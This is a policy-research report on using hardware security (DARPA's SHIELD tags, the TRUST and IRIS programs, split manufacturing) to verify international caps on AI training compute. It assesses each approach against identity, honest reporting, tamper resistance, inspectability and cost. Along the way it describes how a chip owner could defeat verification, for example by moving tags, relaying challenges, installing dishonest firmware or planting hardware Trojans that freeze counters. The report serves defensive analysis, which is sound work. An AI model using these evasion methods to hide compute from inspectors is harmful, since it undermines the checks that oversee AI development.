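# Government hardware-security research programs and the verification of AI chips

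## What verifying AI chips requires

Hardware security is the branch of computer engineering concerned with keeping chips genuine and unaltered and protecting the secrets inside them. The American and British governments have funded research in the field for about two decades. More recently, AI policy researchers have proposed using it for verification, in which one party to an agreement checks that another is following the agreement's rules on AI chips or their use. AI chips are accelerators, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centers, that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Developers use them in very large numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000 chips to train a leading model.

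No international agreement yet limits what AI chips may do. In November 2026 the United States and China were still preparing to discuss shared test methods and warnings about safety problems, and their planned channel for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### A cap on training computation

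Such an agreement might cap the total computation in a training run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats a run above an agreed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer, as a violation that verification would have to detect. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a milder rule, under which the United States and China could exceed the threshold if they declared the run in advance and accepted monitoring. Under either rule, the inspecting party (the state or body that relies on what the chips report) must find out whether a large run took place in a building that the other side controls.

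Domestic law offers little help with verification. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None has included an independent technical check.

Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations, the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report a model. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, might sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training. A run at the cap would then need 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600), or roughly 69 million chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips delivers in 29 days. The same cluster has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the run would use about 8% of them. To rule it out, the inspecting party has to account for more than 92% of the cluster's time. If a state has ten million such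 chips, the run would use less than 0.1% of their annual chip-hours, and the inspecting party would have to account for more than 99.9%.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this approach compute accounting. The data center keeps a record of what its chips did, the inspecting party checks the entries, and the center shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a determined state, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over several distant clusters.

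The accounts cover only chips that the inspecting party knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat tracking new chips and searching for hidden ones as separate tasks. They expect the search to fail first if the cap falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. A chip with a lock that blocked forbidden work would be of little use even at a hidden site. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, see major technical obstacles to such locks and a risk that a government would abuse them.

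### Identity and honest reporting

An inspecting party might query every declared chip once a day for the number of operations it has performed. The chip owner, meaning the company or state that holds the chip, may have a reason to cheat. The easiest way would be to have something other than the chip send the reply. For example, the owner could write a program that imitates an idle accelerator while the real one trains a forbidden model.

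The usual defense against imitation is a private key, a secret number stored in the chip and used to make digital signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only a holder of the private key can make one. An owner who extracts the key can therefore still imitate the chip, and Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location. The first of five requirements is therefore that each chip have an identity nobody can clone.

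According to Ansari, the manufacturer of the H100 fuses keys into the chip during production. An alternative is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a device-specific value from random manufacturing variation. Ordinary on-chip memory can serve as a PUF. When the power comes on, small differences between transistors push each memory cell towards 0 or 1, producing a pattern that is nearly the same every time on a given chip but differs between chips. The chip can compute its key from this pattern when needed, so it stores no key that could be read out while the power is off. A PUF identifies the chip but, as O'Gara and colleagues caution, does not protect the rest of it.

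A genuine chip can still send a false count. Firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls it, determines what the chip transmits, and an owner who replaced the firmware could make the chip sign half the true number. Attestation is the standard remedy. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes it as a signed report that ties a measurement of the running software to the identity of the hardware. It works in three steps:

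1. **Measure.** As the chip starts, a small piece of code computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes.
2. **Sign.** The chip signs the hash together with a random number that the inspecting party has just sent. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report.
3. **Compare.** The inspecting party checks the signature and compares the hash with a reference value, the fingerprint of the approved firmware.

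The weak point is the code that takes the first measurement, since no earlier code measures it. Engineers call such a component a root of trust because the rest of the system's security depends on it working correctly. One example is the start-up code that a manufacturer writes permanently into a chip's read-only memory. If that code is malicious, it can report the approved firmware's fingerprint while the chip runs different firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to open sample chips and scan the memory itself. They also note that the manufacturer, which normally supplies the reference value, may belong to the other side. The two parties might then have to produce the value together by simulating a compliant start-up.

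Even a perfect start-up check would not be enough to verify the cap, because the approved firmware has to stay in place between checks and the inspecting party needs a record of the work done. O'Gara and colleagues propose meters inside the chip that count clock cycles or arithmetic operations, with the chip signing the readings. A signature shows where a reading came from, but it does not show whether the meter was right. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for verification against an adversary, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. The second requirement, honest reporting, therefore covers the whole path from the arithmetic unit to the signed message.

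### The owner as suspect

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about who might attack a system and with what access and resources. In ordinary computer security, the aim is to protect the owner. A bank that buys a server fears network intruders, dishonest staff and perhaps thieves. It wants the server's security features to work, so it installs updates and reports any broken seal.

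In verification, by contrast, the owner has a motive to defeat the mechanism and also controls the building, the electricity and the network. It can take a hundred chips to a laboratory, ruin ninety-nine while learning how they work, and use what it learns on the rest of its stock. O'Gara and colleagues put physical tampering first among the open problems because of this reversal. Baker and colleagues add that a government could direct the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user to act together against the inspecting party. Many established methods would then be useless because they depend on trusting at least one of those firms.

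Other devices have also been designed to resist their owners. Phone makers have long tried to stop customers from installing unapproved operating systems, with more success recently than in the early 2010s, and smart card designers expect the cardholder to attack the card. But much of the research on tampering concerns small, low-power devices like these, whereas an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts and its owner may have the resources of a state.

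Some attacks leave the chip intact. Side-channel attacks use information that leaks through a chip's power use, timing or emissions rather than through its intended outputs. If a chip takes slightly longer to sign with some secret values than with others, an attacker who times thousands of signatures can work out the key. Baker and colleagues mention a 2020 case in which a graduate student with a laptop used a timing attack to break an Intel security module that held a high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for roots of trust and protected computing. Given this record, we can't safely assume that current accelerators would withstand attacks by their owners.

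Other attacks open the package, for instance to cut a wire with a focused ion beam. Defenses include tamper resistance, which makes physical interference hard (such as a hard resin around a circuit board), and tamper evidence, which makes it visible afterwards (such as a seal that nobody can replace without leaving a trace). Some enclosures also erase the keys inside when they detect an attack. In one design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the enclosure itself serves as a PUF. The key depends on the enclosure's electrical properties, so drilling a hole changes the key and makes the encrypted contents unreadable.

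How much protection AI chips need is disputed. Ansari argues that the goal should be tamper evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, since no one can build a chip that is impossible to alter. Random sampling supports this view. If a fraction *p* of the chips shows signs of tampering, the chance of finding at least one in *k* random inspections is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies this formula to spot checks of network records. If an owner altered 8% of a 100,000-chip cluster, enough for one capped run in a year, 50 inspections would have a 98% chance of finding an altered chip. With ten million chips and a correspondingly smaller altered share, a 95% chance would take about 3,800 inspections. That still looks manageable, provided that inspectors can recognize an altered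 chip.

Relying on evidence alone works only if the owner minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a distinction between covert adversaries, who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and open ones, who don't care whether they are discovered. An open adversary could alter all 100,000 chips the day after an inspection and finish its run 29 days later. Inspectors would then have evidence of the violation but would not have prevented it, unless they inspected more often than that. Where verification cannot give enough assurance, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means confirm that they stay off. The third requirement, protection against the owner's physical access, is therefore that the owner cannot alter the chip undetected,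 and any resistance beyond that delays the owner.

### A mechanism every party can inspect

A chip's owner also has reasons to be suspicious. A circuit that reports on the chip's use could also send out trade secrets or military data, and one that can limit the chip could disable it in a crisis. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let American agencies listen in. It never came into wide use because of privacy objections and weaknesses in its design. A foreign government asked to accept American reporting circuits in its data centers would have stronger grounds to refuse than the telephone customers had.

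The inspecting party has to worry about hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip during design or manufacture. A Trojan could be a handful of logic gates that freeze the operation counter after receiving one particular sequence of numbers. Ordinary testing would almost never produce that sequence. The fourth requirement, inspectability, means that every party can check for itself that the mechanism contains no such backdoor, whoever made the chip.

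Detecting a hardware Trojan may be the hardest of the five requirements. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), which concluded that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker can plant the Trojan in a design block that the chipmaker buys from another firm, change the chemical doping of a few transistors, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package. Nobody can repair any of these changes once the chips are in use. Baker and colleagues propose stripping a random sample of chips layer by layer and comparing them with the disclosed design. This would not show whether the disclosed design itself contains a Trojan, and companies would have to reveal some of their most valuable intellectual property.

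Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem. Their device sits on the cables between a data center and the outside world and records hashes of all traffic, which the owner must later match with declared work. Passive optical splitters let the owner see every bit that goes to the inspecting party, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. A secret training run could still take place inside, but the design aims to stop its results from leaving through the monitored cables. Someone also has to watch the building to make sure there are no other cables. If these limitations are acceptable, the accelerator doesn't need to be as easy to inspect, but the site needs to be easier to inspect.

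### Cost across millions of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. The fifth requirement is that verification be affordable, because any expense per chip is repeated across millions of chips.

Silicon area is probably the smallest requirement. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads 10,000 small security blocks over a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The protections also make a cluster harder to run. A sealed enclosure has to let out the accelerator's heat, and it makes failed parts harder to replace. If a tamper sensor misfires once in a thousand years of chip operation, a cluster of 100,000 chips will have about two false alarms a week, each of which may interrupt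 a training run or destroy a working chip.

Mistakes in the hardware are even more serious, because software usually can't fix a flaw in the silicon. Baker and colleagues warn that a bad design could mean replacing millions of accelerators. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Every accelerator sold in the meantime would lack the mechanism, so methods that owners can add to existing chips have a large advantage.

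### Who pays for hardware security

The rest of this report judges every program and proposal on five requirements: identity, honest reporting, protection against the owner's physical access, inspectability by all parties and affordable cost. The public bodies behind them do different kinds of work and can be expected to deliver different results.

In the United States, the main research agency is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays companies and universities to show within a few years that a new technology can work. It does not usually manufacture the technology or require anyone to adopt it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes standards and guidance that federal agencies and their suppliers use. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidizes chip factories and research institutions close to the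 industry. The Department of Defense also runs a Trusted Foundry Program for chips from suppliers it has vetted. Baker and colleagues see this program as a possible source of hardware that an American inspecting party could trust, though a Chinese party would be unlikely to trust it.

Britain's public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, has supported secure processor designs together with industry. The newer Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds riskier projects, somewhat as DARPA does. The National Cyber Security Centre provides security guidance.

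Private funders paid for most of the early work on AI verification. Baker and colleagues record $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposed tamper-protected processor that would sit beside the accelerator and check compliance with agreed rules. They also record a further $2–10 million that a philanthropic organization announced in 2025 for hardware-enabled mechanisms, the wider class of chip features that report on or limit how chips are used.

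## DARPA's SHIELD tag for authenticating chips

In February 2014 DARPA announced the Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense program, or SHIELD, to help the US military find counterfeit chips among the parts it buys. Its contractors developed a radio tag, about as wide as a human hair, for chipmakers to put inside a chip's package. SHIELD is mostly relevant to identity, the first of the five requirements.

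### Counterfeit parts in military equipment

Weapons often stay in service after chipmakers stop producing their parts, so the armed forces buy spares through long chains of distributors. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) describes a Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before final installation. The paper also distinguishes counterfeits from clones. A counterfeit comes from the original manufacturer, but the seller lies about its condition or origin. It may be a used chip with a new label, a chip that failed its factory test, or one from an unlicensed production run. A clone is a copy or lookalike made by someone else, possibly with altered functions.

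Nobody knows how many counterfeit parts the government uses, according to Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019). Serge Leef, who managed SHIELD in its last years, told the outlet that recycled parts are very hard to tell from new ones. Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics* gives a military estimate that up to 15% of spare and replacement parts are counterfeit. It also reports that US customs officers seized 5.6 million counterfeit chips between November 2007 and May 2010, all bound for military contractors and commercial aviation. Counterfeits turned up in mission computers of the Missile Defense Agency. Foreign Policy Association's *DARPA to Take On Counterfeit Goods* describes another case, in an ice detection module on the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft. Reports of catastrophic failures are rare, though,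 so the case for SHIELD rested on the number of counterfeits and the harm they might cause.

In December 2015 federal agents arrested three men for selling counterfeit Intel chips. One of them had also asked an undercover agent for 22 military-grade Xilinx chips. When the agent replied that somebody would have to steal them from a Navy base, the man offered to supply fakes to leave in their place. An inspecting party would worry about a similar swap, in which the owner of a declared data center leaves dummy accelerators in the racks and uses the real ones somewhere else.

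### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes the program's goal as making counterfeiting too complex and time-consuming to be profitable. The agency wanted a "dielet", a piece of silicon 100 micrometers on each side that fits inside a chip's package. DARPA wrote in 2015 that the tag would have up to 100,000 transistors, use less than 50 microwatts and cost a fraction of a cent. It would store a secret key and contain a complete encryption engine.

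The tag has no battery. A pen-like probe, held within half a millimeter, supplies power by induction and exchanges data with the tag by radio. DARPA wanted sensors that work without power, since anyone attacking the chip would tamper with it while the tag was off. Such a sensor must change physically and permanently when someone X-rays the package, opens it or melts its solder, and the tag reports the change the next time a probe powers it. The manufacturing process was also meant to make the tag so fragile that it would break if someone tried to remove it.

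### How one authentication works

SRI International, a research institute in California, built one of the two prototype tags. Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, explain how the company prepared it. While the tags are still part of an uncut silicon wafer, SRI writes a 64-bit identification number and a 256-bit secret key into each tag's permanent memory. It stores the same number and key on a remote server. A later check then goes roughly as follows:

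1. The user holds the probe against the package. The probe powers the tag, which transmits its identification number.
2. A phone or tablet attached to the probe forwards the number over the internet. The server looks up the matching key and picks a challenge, a number that nobody can predict.
3. The probe passes the challenge to the tag. The tag encrypts it with the secret key, using the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and sends back the result.
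4. The server encrypts the same challenge with its own copy of the key. If the two results match, the user's screen shows a pass.

The exchange takes one or two seconds. As in attestation, each challenge is new, so a recorded reply is useless. If a part doesn't respond, or its data conflict with the database, the user sets it aside for closer inspection.

AES is symmetric, so the tag and the server hold the same secret. Anyone who copied SHIELD's server database could therefore manufacture tags that pass, which would not be possible with the public keys that check signatures. SRI kept its keys in Amazon's commercial key-management service. Leef described the process somewhat differently in AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, saying that the factory reads each tag's identity from a PUF. Even with a PUF, the server needs data to check the tag's replies against.

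### What the contractors built

DARPA awarded $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to SRI and $4.1 million to Draper Laboratory, according to Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015). Scientific American put the whole program at $50 million over four years. In 2015 the contractors were still using dummy tags to learn how to cut, sort and place objects the size of a dust speck.

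Both main contractors reached the target width, but their tags were thicker than the 10 micrometers that Scientific American had reported as the plan. Northrop Grumman's tag, described in *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”*, was 20 micrometers thick and used a 14-nanometer manufacturing process. SRI's was 30 micrometers thick and used an older 28-nanometer process. SRI put its tag into a small recess in the package of a Xilinx chip and demonstrated a complete authentication with its own reader and server.

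Kerry Bernstein, who managed the program before Leef, told Scientific American that the prototypes met most of DARPA's criteria, but the article does not list the ones they missed. The tamper sensors are the least documented part of the design. Leef told AFCEA that the tag could detect heating and X-rays, and that removing it would destroy it or set off the sensors. However, SRI's descriptions of its own tag cover the radio, memory and encryption but not sensors, and neither contractor appears to have published how often the sensors detected an attack or gave a false alarm.

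The price is also uncertain. In January 2019 Leef called one cent a target, but in the AFCEA interview, from around 2019, he said the tag cost less than a penny, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. The silicon alone could easily be that cheap. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about seven million tags. If sawing and defects wasted half, the rest would still bring in $35,000 at a cent each, several times what the wafer costs to make. Handling is probably the larger expense. In SRI's business model, a chipmaker would ship finished products to a SHIELD facility, which would install the tags and send the products on.

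SHIELD's third phase was to demonstrate the tag in an electronics supply chain, and the Pentagon planned a trial by 2019. DARPA's program page now lists SHIELD as complete but gives no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere. Leef told AFCEA that the technology had reached readiness level 6, meaning a prototype works in a realistic test environment, and that DARPA was looking for organizations to take it over. He said a large defense contractor was considering it, as was the team behind a future weapons platform, and some chip companies were discussing licenses. He named none of them, and there is no public sign that any went ahead. DARPA planned to build on SHIELD in its next chip-security program, AISS.

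### From a genuine tag to an honest accelerator

A register of AI accelerators would list every declared chip with its owner and location, and inspectors would visit the sites to check the entries. Printed serial numbers are easy to copy. If each package contained a SHIELD tag, inspectors would catch an owner who moved the same accelerators between sites ahead of their visits, because the same identification numbers would appear twice. The tag also works while the accelerator is off, which could help inspectors check chips that are in storage or that an agreement requires the owner to keep off.

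When a SHIELD tag passes authentication, this shows that something within reach of the probe used an enrolled key. To conclude that the original accelerator is present and unmodified, an inspector has to assume that the tag is still in its original package, that nobody has changed the rest of the package, and that the probe is talking to a tag in front of it. An owner could try to make any of these assumptions false. Bernstein and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the tag as guaranteeing the authenticity of the chip it sits in.

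The simplest attack is to move the tag. Suppose an owner wants 8,000 accelerators for a hidden site, about the number that could finish a run at the 10^26 cap in a year. It could move their tags to broken chips and leave those chips in the declared racks, where each would pass the tag check. SHIELD relies on the tag's fragility and sensors to prevent this, which may well be enough against a counterfeiter. If moving a tag intact cost $10,000, no counterfeiter would do it to sell a $50 part. But moving 8,000 tags would cost a state $80 million, less than 3% of the price of a 100,000-chip cluster at $30,000 per accelerator.

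An inspector could detect a broken chip by having the accelerator sign a message with its own built-in key. But the inspector would then rely mainly on that key, with the tag only as a second check.

Later designs bind the tag more closely to the object. *A Packageless Anti Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub THz Wave Scattering* (2024), from a group at MIT, describes a tag that uses very high-frequency radio waves to read the random pattern in the glue that attaches it. Peeling the tag off and gluing it to something else would change the pattern. The tag's chip measures 4.2 square millimeters, 420 times the area of a SHIELD tag, but the difference matters little on an accelerator. Route Fifty describes another approach, in which the company DUST Identity coats parts with microscopic diamond dust and records the pattern as a fingerprint. Either method would make it harder to move the identifier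 to another object, and either could be applied to accelerators already in use. However, both authenticate a surface, and an owner might alter the chip without disturbing that surface.

SHIELD's sensors were supposed to detect such alterations from inside the package. The main silicon die of an H100 covers roughly 800 square millimeters, about 80,000 times the tag's area, so an attacker could work far from the sensors. Factories solder finished packages to circuit boards at well over 200 °C and often X-ray the joints afterwards, so a sensor that records soldering or X-rays would also record normal assembly. Inspectors would need a reading from just after assembly and a sensor that could still register a second event.

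Some changes would be undetectable by any sensor. An owner can install dishonest firmware without touching the package, and the tag will still pass authentication because it is not connected to the accelerator's circuits. The tag will also authenticate a chip if the factory built a hardware Trojan into it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest building the tag's circuits into unused space on the chip, which would at least stop an owner from moving the tag to another chip. The tag still could not verify firmware unless engineers connected it to the accelerator's start-up process, which would make it an ordinary root of trust.

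Scientific American reported that the check would include a GPS position, which presumably comes from the phone, because a tag that runs on 50 microwatts for a second or two is very unlikely to contain a GPS receiver. An owner that took the readings itself could rig the phone. A relay might fool even an inspector with a trusted phone, because a radio hidden in the declared package could forward the challenge to the real tag and return its answer. If the real tag were 1,000 kilometers away, the detour would add about 10 milliseconds over optical fiber, too little to notice in a check that takes more than a second. An inspector would have to time the radio exchange itself far more precisely, or examine the package for a relay.

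### SHIELD against the five requirements

SHIELD partly meets the identity requirement. A tag with a secret key is much harder to clone than a serial number, and SRI showed that such a tag can work at the size DARPA wanted. However, SHIELD identifies the tag rather than the chip, and its security depends on nobody copying the keys from the server.

SHIELD does not help with honest reporting, because the tag cannot count operations, measure firmware or keep a record of work, and it responds only when someone holds a probe to it.

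The SHIELD tag's sensors and fragile construction were meant to protect it from an owner with physical access, but no tests have been published, so their strength is unknown. DARPA also aimed only to make counterfeiting unprofitable, which is too low a standard for an owner with a state's budget.

**Inspectability.** Because the tag has no wire to the accelerator, it can't disable the chip or read its data, so a foreign owner would have less to fear from it than from a reporting circuit. With 100,000 transistors, it is also small enough for both sides to take samples apart and examine them, though the sensors make this awkward. The shared secret is a larger obstacle, because whichever side ran the server could forge tags. Each side could instead put its own tag in every package and keep its own keys, or the designers could switch to public-key signatures, which would take more area and power.

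At one cent each, SHIELD tags for the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would cost about $200,000 before installation. Reading them would cost more, because the probe has to come within half a millimeter of the tag, and in a working server a metal cooling plate covers the accelerator. At two seconds per chip, reading the tags in a 100,000-chip cluster would take only 56 hours, but inspectors would first have to shut down and open each server, unless the manufacturer placed the tag where a probe could reach it. Checking only a sample of the chips would reduce the work. Building a small reader permanently into each server would also reduce it, but the owner would then have physical access to the reader as well as the chips.

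## Checking that a chip matches its design

A chip that left the factory with a hardware Trojan can still have a genuine tag and key, so finding the Trojan requires comparing the finished chip with its design. Four American programs worked on this comparison or on ways to make it easier. DARPA ran TRUST (Trusted Integrated Circuits) from about 2007 and IRIS (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits) from 2010. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited bids for Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) in 2011 and later ran RAVEN, which worked on imaging whole chips quickly.

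### TRUST and its targets

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that foreign factories could insert malicious circuits into military chips. Collins (2007), in *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, assumed an adversary with a modern chip industry, skilled people and plenty of time. Collins, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, wanted proof that a delivered chip does what its design specifies and nothing more. Ordinary factory tests address the first requirement by checking the functions the designer specified.

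*Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) divides the program into three tasks, covering the design of custom chips, the manufacture of those chips in an untrusted foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs), and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the user configures after purchase. The University of Southern California supplied test chips, MIT Lincoln Laboratory led a red team that played the attacker, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked out how to score the results.

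DARPA's TRUST program treated any change to a chip, harmful or not, as something to detect. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives the targets for the first of three one-year phases. Contractors had to find 90% of the altered transistors (80% in the custom design task) and wrongly flag no more than one unaltered transistor in 1,000. They had 480 hours of human and machine time for a chip with 100,000 transistors. Later phases were to use larger chips, allow less time and set stricter rates.

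The score depends heavily on how finely a test can locate a change. Collins's 2007 slides give the example of a chip with a million transistors, two of them malicious and both inside an adder made of 2,048. One test examines single transistors. It finds one of the two and raises four false alarms, for a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of four in a million. A second test can narrow a fault down only to the adder. It flags both malicious transistors but also the 2,046 good ones around them, for a false alarm rate of about two in 1,000. Both tests would have failed the first phase, the first because of its detection rate and the second because of its false alarm rate.

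These targets wouldn't work for an AI accelerator. At one false alarm per 1,000 transistors, the first-phase chip would produce about 100 false alarms, which engineers could check by hand. An H100 has 800,000 times as many transistors and would produce 80 million. DARPA's page on TRUST gives no results, and the final detection rates do not seem to be public.

### Taking a chip apart

The method for the foundry task was reverse engineering. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on the subject and describe the usual procedure, to which an inspector adds a comparison at the end:

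1. **Open the package.** Acid removes a plastic package. If several pieces of silicon sit under one metal lid, engineers mill the lid off.
2. **Slice a sample.** Engineers often cut one chip straight through to learn the material and thickness of each layer. They then need a second chip for the remaining steps. TRUST contractors could strip only one device, which Collins counted among the difficulties.
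3. **Strip and photograph.** Engineers polish or etch away one layer at a time, keeping the surface flat and stopping before they damage the next layer. A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer in small, overlapping tiles.
4. **Assemble the images.** Software joins the tiles into one picture per layer and aligns the pictures in a stack, so that engineers can follow a wire from one layer to another.
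5. **Reconstruct the circuit.** Software picks out the transistors, the wires and the vertical connections between layers, often by matching them against a library of standard building blocks. The result is a netlist, which lists the components and how they connect.
6. **Compare.** Engineers check the result against the design file that the foundry received. Foundries routinely add dummy metal and cut holes in wide wires so that the layers polish evenly, and Wilt and colleagues warn that the comparison has to ignore such changes.

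An inspector without the design file can compare the images with those of a "golden chip", one known to be correct, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains. Rival states would first have to agree on which chip was golden. Pictures of the wiring don't show Trojans made by changing the doping of transistors, so the inspector has to map the doped regions too.

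Imaging speed is the main obstacle for large chips. Suppose a microscope records ten million pixels per second and each pixel is 5 nanometers wide, a reasonable size for a current accelerator. Each layer of an H100, at 800 square millimeters, would then require 3.2 × 10^13 pixels, or 37 days of continuous scanning. Fifteen layers would take a year and a half, not counting time for polishing or correcting mistakes. RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) was IARPA's attempt to remove this bottleneck. Several microscopes can share the work, but Karadağ and colleagues estimate that the preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars.

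Published research is an unreliable basis for an inspection regime. Karadağ and colleagues tested all 30 sets of software, images and other materials that researchers had released with the 187 papers, and could reproduce the main results for only seven. They also found that academic work is falling further behind current manufacturing processes. Government laboratories may well do better, but a rival state has no reason to trust their claims.

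### Looking without cutting

DARPA's IRIS program was for buyers who lack a chip's design file. The program page, *IRIS*, describes the goal as working out a chip's function from limited specifications without destroying the chip. Part of the task was to determine how the components connect, which is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast in every case as the circuit grows. DARPA also wanted to predict from a few samples how long a type of chip would last. The program page gives no numerical targets.

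One result of this research was an infrared scanning microscope. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *DARPA Technology Identifies Counterfeit Microelectronics* (2014), SRI International delivered it to the Navy's center at Crane, Indiana, in 2014. The microscope scans a chip with a narrow laser beam and gives information about the chip's construction and how its transistors work. The Navy planned to use it on suspect parts, including chips that police had confiscated. Research continued for some years, and Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III* records a grant that ran until May 2018.

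An inspecting party may be unable to get the design from the vendor, much like the buyer DARPA had in mind. But an H100 has about 100 transistors per square micrometer, so an ordinary infrared spot, a little under a micrometer wide, covers dozens of them. Better optics narrow the spot, but the method would still be better suited to comparing the behavior of two accelerators than to finding a few extra transistors in one.

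### What a destroyed sample can show

A stripped chip no longer works, so inspecting it is useful only if the result applies to other chips. The result applies to the rest of the batch if the foundry printed every chip from the same masks, the stencils that carry the design. If a Trojan is in those masks, every chip has it and one sample is enough. But a foundry might pay for a second set of masks and put the Trojan into only some of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes this as plausible when the attack is worth more than the masks cost, and concludes that destroying a few chips can't show that a batch is free of Trojans. In 2007, Collins listed as unsolved the related problem of determining whether all the chips on a single wafer are identical.

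As with inspections for tampering, *n* random samples miss every altered chip with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the altered share. Take a cluster of 100,000 accelerators and 300 samples, which would cost $9 million at $30,000 each:

- With 1,000 altered chips, *p* is 1%, and the samples miss them all with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%.
- With ten altered chips, *p* is 0.01%, and the probability is 0.9999^300, or about 97%. To bring it down to 5%, inspectors would have to destroy about 30,000 chips by this formula.

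The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the stock, but 30,000 chips is nearly a third of 100,000. An exact calculation gives about 26,000, still about a quarter of the cluster. The formula also assumes that inspectors draw at random from all the chips, that the owner can't swap a chip after the draw, and that the laboratory recognizes every altered chip it receives. If the laboratory recognizes only half of them, inspectors need about twice as many samples.

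How small *p* can be depends on the Trojan's purpose. Hiding a training run at the cap would require Trojans in about 8% of this cluster's chips, and sampling a few dozen chips would very probably find one. A foreign Trojan that leaks the owner's data might need to be in only ten chips. Sampling therefore protects the inspecting party from undercounting much better than it protects the chip owner from espionage.

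### Dividing the work between two foundries

TIC was meant to stop a foundry from inserting a useful Trojan. An advanced foreign foundry makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest wires, and a trusted American factory, which can use older equipment, adds the remaining wires on top. The first foundry doesn't see the whole circuit, so it should not know where to attack. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the idea to a proposal that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford made to DARPA around 2006.

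In *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, Polla (2011) planned three phases over 48 months, moving from a 130-nanometer process to a 22-nanometer one. He wanted near 100% assurance against malicious circuits, with contractors either detecting them or leaving them without power. His example targets for wiring density rose from more than 50% in the first phase to 100% in the last, presumably relative to a chip made in one place.

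Perez and Pagliarini cite demonstrations in which split chips worked with almost no manufacturing faults and about 5% lower performance. The chips' security is much less certain. Design software places connected components close together to keep wires short, so a foundry can guess many of the missing connections from the layout. In Perez and Pagliarini's survey, some researchers claim to recover the circuit almost perfectly, while others have little success. Before TIC began, Wilt and colleagues argued that hiding a design is inadequate against a state if it would stop only a hacker or a criminal.

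The method has a more basic flaw for an international agreement. Perez and Pagliarini point out that it protects nothing once the attacker has the full netlist, but the other side can't inspect a verification chip whose netlist is secret. The parties would have to choose between hiding the circuit from the foundry and showing it to each other.

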